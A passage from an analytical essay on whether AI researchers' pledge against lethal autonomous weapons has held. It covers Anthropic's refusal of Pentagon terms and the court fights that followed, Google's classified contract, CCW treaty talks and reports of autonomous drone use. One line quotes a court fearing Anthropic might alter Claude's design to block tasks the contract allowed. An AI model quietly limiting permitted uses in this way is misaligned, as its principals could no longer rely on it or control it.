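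The same software could therefore run a weapon that the pledge allows or one that it forbids. Entering the contest did not clearly break the pledge, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise not to support the forbidden kind, since the entrants could not know which kind the Pentagon would field. Musk is the strongest case here against the view that signing a pledge constrains people. He was one of the most famous signers, and he controls the companies, so he could have refused on his own.

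The organisers planned a six-month contest, but it has run longer. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon had not yet named a winner, but it announced progress and said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### Anthropic holds to its contract

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful comparison because its refusal did not rest on the pledge. It was founded in 2021, so it was not among the organisations that signed in 2018. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025, and its terms ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

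In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which let the government use a system for any purpose it considers lawful, with no further limits from the supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

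Anthropic's limits were narrower than the pledge's. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company had applied to the drone-swarm contest during the dispute. Anthropic judged that its proposal did not cross its red lines, and the Pentagon did not select the proposal. A signer of the pledge would have found that application harder to justify, because the pledge covers development as well as use.

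Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the rulings so far are split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the department thought its contract allowed. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

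The dispute shows that a company can keep to its limits under severe pressure if its leaders want to and its contract supports them. It also gives the government a new argument, because the appeals court has accepted that fear of a supplier being unreliable can justify excluding that supplier from military work.

Leading signers did little in public to help Anthropic. Turner, who writes as turntrout, recounts that at a conference in Paris on 25 February he asked Russell and Bengio to speak up for the company and against unregulated killer robots. Bengio's office declined. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage and spoke of polling the members of the association he had founded, but by Turner's account the association never held the poll, and neither it nor Russell issued a statement. This is one man's account, but even if it is complete, nobody broke the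 pledge, which obliges signers to keep out of weapons work themselves but not to defend others who refuse it.

### Google's classified contract

Many Google employees wanted their company to take the same position as Anthropic. About 250 people signed a petition, organised by Turner, that asked Dean to stop any deal allowing autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On Monday 27 April a larger group wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified military work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports more than 580 signers. Google signed a classified contract at four that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

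The contract lets the government use Google's system for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but "should not" is only a wish and does not prohibit that use. Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

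The contract is also why the ethics review in February mattered less than it seemed to. A reviewer can recognise a drone-swarm contest as a weapons project and object to it. But under a general contract, the Pentagon can connect the same model to a weapon without sending Google a new proposal, so reviewers may have nothing to assess.

Turner resigned over the contract. In his essay, published as turntrout, he argues that pledge signers such as Dean and Hassabis were now supporting lethal autonomous weapons, because they were building the best AI they could for a company that had given up its power to restrict a customer who wanted such weapons. He rejects the excuse that they don't know what the customer does with the model. In March, he had told himself that Dean would logically have to quit if Google signed the contract.

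Turner wrote his essay after trying and failing to stop the deal. He describes private conversations only in outline and warns that readers cannot check his account. He says he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force, with a neutral auditor to check compliance. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict. Turner also had lunch with Dean, who did not take up his idea of leading a review board. Because the final contract has no binding limits, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave. That inference is weak because Dean may have objected strongly and lost.

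There is a reasonable case that the signers have kept their word. Google itself promised nothing to FLI. It sells the Pentagon access to a general-purpose model, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that this stops short of building special models for the military. Both parties have stated in writing that they do not intend the system for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Nobody has shown publicly that Gemini selects targets in any weapon. A DeepMind researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning also improves it for hospitals and schools, and if that work counts as supporting weapons, most AI research might too.

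This defence works for an ordinary engineer, but less well for DeepMind, which signed as an organisation and builds the model that Google sold. The evidence so far does not prove that the contract breaches the pledge, but the signers can no longer tell whether they are keeping their promise, because the work is classified and Google gave up the right to refuse particular uses.

Hassabis has a more general reason for staying. He told a biographer, in a passage Turner quotes, that people inside the company can help decide safety questions when they come up. This argument is sound when insiders win concessions. In this case, the clause on autonomous weapons was still non-binding, even though hundreds of employees protested and several of the company's most senior scientists had signed the pledge. The insiders may have prevented something worse, but there is no public sign of it.

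Few people left. A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts, saying that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, stopped working the day after the news of the classified contract and resigned in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave. Together with the surveys, these numbers suggest that many researchers disapprove, some hundreds will sign a letter to their employer, and only a few will resign.

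### What the refusals cost the Pentagon

The best evidence that protest affected the government comes from a New York Times report of 18 March 2026, which turntrout quotes. Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. Their doubts grew when some Google researchers, including Dean, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits. A former official said some in the administration feared Google might back out again.

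If this is right, a protest by employees was still making their company look unreliable eight years later, which is the effect that supporters of the pledge hope for. But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon signed with Google less than six weeks after the report despite the officials' doubts. The officials also had Maven and the court brief in mind, and nothing in the report suggests that they worried about Dean's promise to FLI.

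The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI said its contract protected the same red lines, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. On 1 May the department named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

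Changing suppliers was still a burden. The department allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that its staff and contractors had come to depend on it. But a burden this small does not change a state's decision to arm, and the department has acted to reduce it. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said after the May agreements that the department would never again rely on a single AI provider. With eight companies under contract, it would lose less if one refused than it did when Anthropic refused.

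## What states did in the UN talks and on the battlefield

Because refusals have hindered the Pentagon so little, the pledge is most likely to restrain states through the treaty its signers asked for. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but after twelve years they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### A forum where one party can say no

The talks take place under the CCW, a framework convention from 1980. The main treaty contains general rules, and its parties add protocols that prohibit or restrict particular weapons. They have added five, including the one on blinding lasers. The most recent, from 2003, covers unexploded shells and other explosive remnants of war (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

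The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that this lets any single country stop an agreement. One country can block the text of a protocol, the mandate to negotiate one, or even the agenda of a meeting.

One argument for the consensus rule is that powerful states take part because nobody can outvote them, and that a protocol they accept covers the armies that matter most. This worked for blinding lasers, which those states could do without. When they want a weapon, though, the rule lets the states with the most to lose from a ban control the outcome.

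### From expert meetings to a draft text

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. The most important are that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

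The second of these resembles the pledge's moral argument about blame, but states drew a weaker conclusion from it. The guiding principles, which like the pledge are not binding, allow an army to use autonomous weapons as long as some commander is responsible for them.

Most of the later drafting followed a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, along with those designed to attack people. For the others, it proposed limiting the kinds of target and the area and duration of an attack, and requiring a human supervisor who can step in. A ship's missile defence, one of the systems Scharre thought the real dispute was about, would fall in the second tier.

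A ban could cover fewer weapons than the pledge does, depending on where states draw the line between the tiers. The ICRC's version would prohibit roughly what the signers promised not to build. Other versions would ban only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, so an army could field an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers, provided it can tell them from civilians. Under the pledge, a signer would still have to refuse to work on such a weapon.

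In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 states willing to negotiate on the basis of this text at the end of 2025, another 26 in March 2026 and four more at the group's last session, for a total of 76. Seventy of these were CCW parties, a majority of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus.

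The 76 had endorsed versions of the text under discussion up to 31 August, when that last session opened, but the text changed during the session. In a September 2026 report carried by Geo News, the news agency AFP described the result as an agreement by nearly 130 countries on a definition and a first step towards treaty talks. Løvold called it a heavily watered-down report and blamed the United States and Russia. Both descriptions can be true, because every party accepted the text only after the objectors had weakened it.

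### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so votes there show what governments think when they cannot block the result. The United States voted for the Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024). It voted against the third, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The October 2026 figures, from Løvold, are for a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly does.

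| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Late 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
| October 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Not against | Against |

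Between the second American vote and the third, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president and the resolutions became more demanding. The first resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General, and the second led to consultations open to every state. In the third, the Assembly asked the CCW parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The change of president probably explains the American vote against the third resolution more than the wording does. On the same day in 2025, the United States also voted against a much milder resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged for states to exchange views in Geneva.

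The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024, but Biden's officials also opposed new binding rules and instead promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI. The American position has therefore changed less than its votes have.

Military threats can weaken support for arms control, as a smaller shift in the voting records shows. Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all voted for the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Four of them decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, but only Poland abstained again in that year's vote.

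### What the main powers want

Løvold reports that the United States and Russia prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the CCW is the right forum. It can safely support that forum because it has a veto there. Israel also thinks existing law is sufficient, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists it with Russia and the United States as an opponent in November 2026.

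The other side is a large group that includes Austria, Brazil, Mexico and most African states. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have at some point supported a legally binding instrument. The figure of 76 above is lower because it includes only states ready to start from the Geneva text. The 163 votes in October 2026 were for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be non-binding.

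FLI lists China among the countries that support a ban. In April 2018, Chinese diplomats told the expert group that they wanted one, but only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave China free to develop and build them.

Their definition narrows the ban much further. In a working paper that month, China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons in question:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
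- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what humans expect.

Human Rights Watch (2024) uses a much wider definition than China's. It is close to the one in the 2015 letter and covers the letter's quadcopter. The Chinese definition excludes that quadcopter if its owner can recall it by radio or if it attacks only people who match its criteria. Hardly any general would want a weapon that meets all five of China's conditions, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

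In 2022 China proposed its own two tiers, "unacceptable" systems that states should ban and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate, but it described the unacceptable tier in nearly the same terms. China therefore does support a ban, but one that covers almost nothing an army is likely to buy. That support is not a sign that the researchers' norm has influenced China's government. China's abstentions in New York fit this reading, since it has avoided openly opposing the majority's text without committing to it.

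### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the parties had to decide on the next step at their review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of two years, ending with a draft protocol in 2028.

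António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged the delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Brussels Times put the number at nearly 100 (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

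Løvold gives the most detailed account of the final days. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The decisive sessions were closed, so parts of his account rest on what delegates told him.

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Objectors had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The compromise offered on Friday afternoon was a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework.

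The majority then gave way step by step to win over Russia and the United States. The "framework protocol" became a plain protocol. The next draft proposed an instrument with both binding and non-binding rules, which states would presume to be a protocol, and the draft after that dropped the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was down to a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had asked for. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

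The parties will therefore work until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force they have not settled. The replacement of "negotiate" drew most of the attention, but the other deletions probably matter more, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. In Geneva, a state that dislikes the result in 2028 can say that it never agreed to a binding text or to any prohibitions.

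Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded to reporters that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. She has a point, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument, while the old one was only to formulate elements of one. Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), and asked frustrated states to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard".

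Tegmark understates the change in the mandate, but his forecast of more years without a solution seems right. Russia still has its veto, and nothing that happened in November gave Russia a reason not to use it again in 2028.

### A treaty made somewhere else

The obvious alternative is the General Assembly, which Human Rights Watch (2024) describes as a forum where any member state can contribute. A majority can start negotiations and adopt a text. A group of states could also negotiate on its own, as the governments behind the landmine treaty did.

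Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, are the closest precedent because states in the CCW failed to agree on them too. Norway and other states completed a ban outside the CCW in 2008. More than 100 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The treaty still had some effect on outsiders. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, saying that the political environment had made it difficult to get foreign sales approved. The treaty did not stop Russia and Ukraine from firing them at each other after 2022, or the United States from supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

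The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful case. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained in that vote but joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power may eventually join a treaty it did not vote for.

A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be stricter than anything Russia would accept in the CCW. It would bind its members, including some that make drones or drone parts, and give banks and companies elsewhere a reason to avoid the weapons. It could not oblige the United States, Russia, China or Israel to do anything, and its members could not inspect those countries' arsenals. For Poland or Estonia, joining would look like the one-sided restraint that critics of the pledge warn about, because neighboring Russia would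 still be free to arm.

### What the researchers contributed

Researchers did reach the delegates. Russell testified to the CCW states in April 2015, and campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* at an event in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of the expert group's first meeting. Millions watched the film online. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the group, told reporters that week that robots were not taking over the world, and warned against dramatising the issue. The group then agreed only to meet again. There is no public record of the film changing any government's position, but it gave campaigners a name for the weapons, and FLI still uses that name.

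The European Parliament made the clearest official citation of the signatures. The preamble to its September 2018 resolution calling for a ban listed the 2015 letter, the company founders' 2017 letter and the pledge, which was then two months old. This is documented influence, but only on a body that has no army and cannot decide EU member states' defence policy.

Other apparent signs of the researchers' influence are weaker. In 2025 states on the General Assembly's disarmament committee expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to non-state actors, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2015 letter contains all three concerns, but Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had raised similar ones in a 2013 report, before the CCW took up the subject. States may have got them from him,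 from campaigners or from their own advisers.

The founders' letter and the expert group both date from 2017, but the letter did not lead to the group's creation. Governments had decided to create the group in December 2016, and it already existed when the founders wrote to it.

FLI's lobbying is easier to document than the effect of the signatures it collected. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN Human Rights Office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Ministers there called for negotiations to begin in November. Four of the six governments, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico, were among the seven that formally proposed this a few weeks later. But Austria and Brazil had already asked for a negotiating mandate in 2018. FLI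 was helping governments that agreed with it, while the outcome depended on Russia and the United States, where it had persuaded no one with the power to change policy.

### What armies are doing

A 2012 Pentagon directive, rewritten in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It does not prohibit them. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

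"Judgment" is a weaker standard than the "meaningful human control" that the letter's signers wanted. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley has exercised judgment about the valley, the time and the type of target, even though the drone picks the tank. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without approval from Congress or the states negotiating in Geneva.

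Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, without an operator choosing the target. Israel sold it to China. The Harpy attacks equipment, though, while the pledge is about killing people.

Evidence that drones have found and attacked people on their own is much less certain. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 against retreating troops the year before, and that it was programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any particular drone had operated in this mode, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve the attack.

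In Ukraine, heavy jamming has given both armies a strong reason to make their drones more autonomous. In the most common arrangement, the operator chooses a target and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, after the signal fails. In October 2023 a Ukrainian developer told New Scientist that its Saker Scout drones had carried out a small number of strikes without human oversight. The developer had a product to sell, but the claim is technically believable.

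In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The army denied that the system selected targets for attack. If the report is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a human approved every strike, but few people would call a 20-second review meaningful control.

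Outsiders can rarely settle such cases, because one drone may have both a manual and an autonomous mode, and its wreckage seldom shows which was on. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their drones can do, and armies accused of unlawful killings have reason to insist that a person was in charge. Tegmark said in November 2026 that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians". ABC News reported that activists describe some strikes by drones acting independently, but that armies have not deployed them widely. ABC's more cautious account fits the evidence better. But jamming in Ukraine will keep pushing armies towards drones that need no operator, and armies that come to rely on them will have more to give up if the talks produce a ban in 2028.
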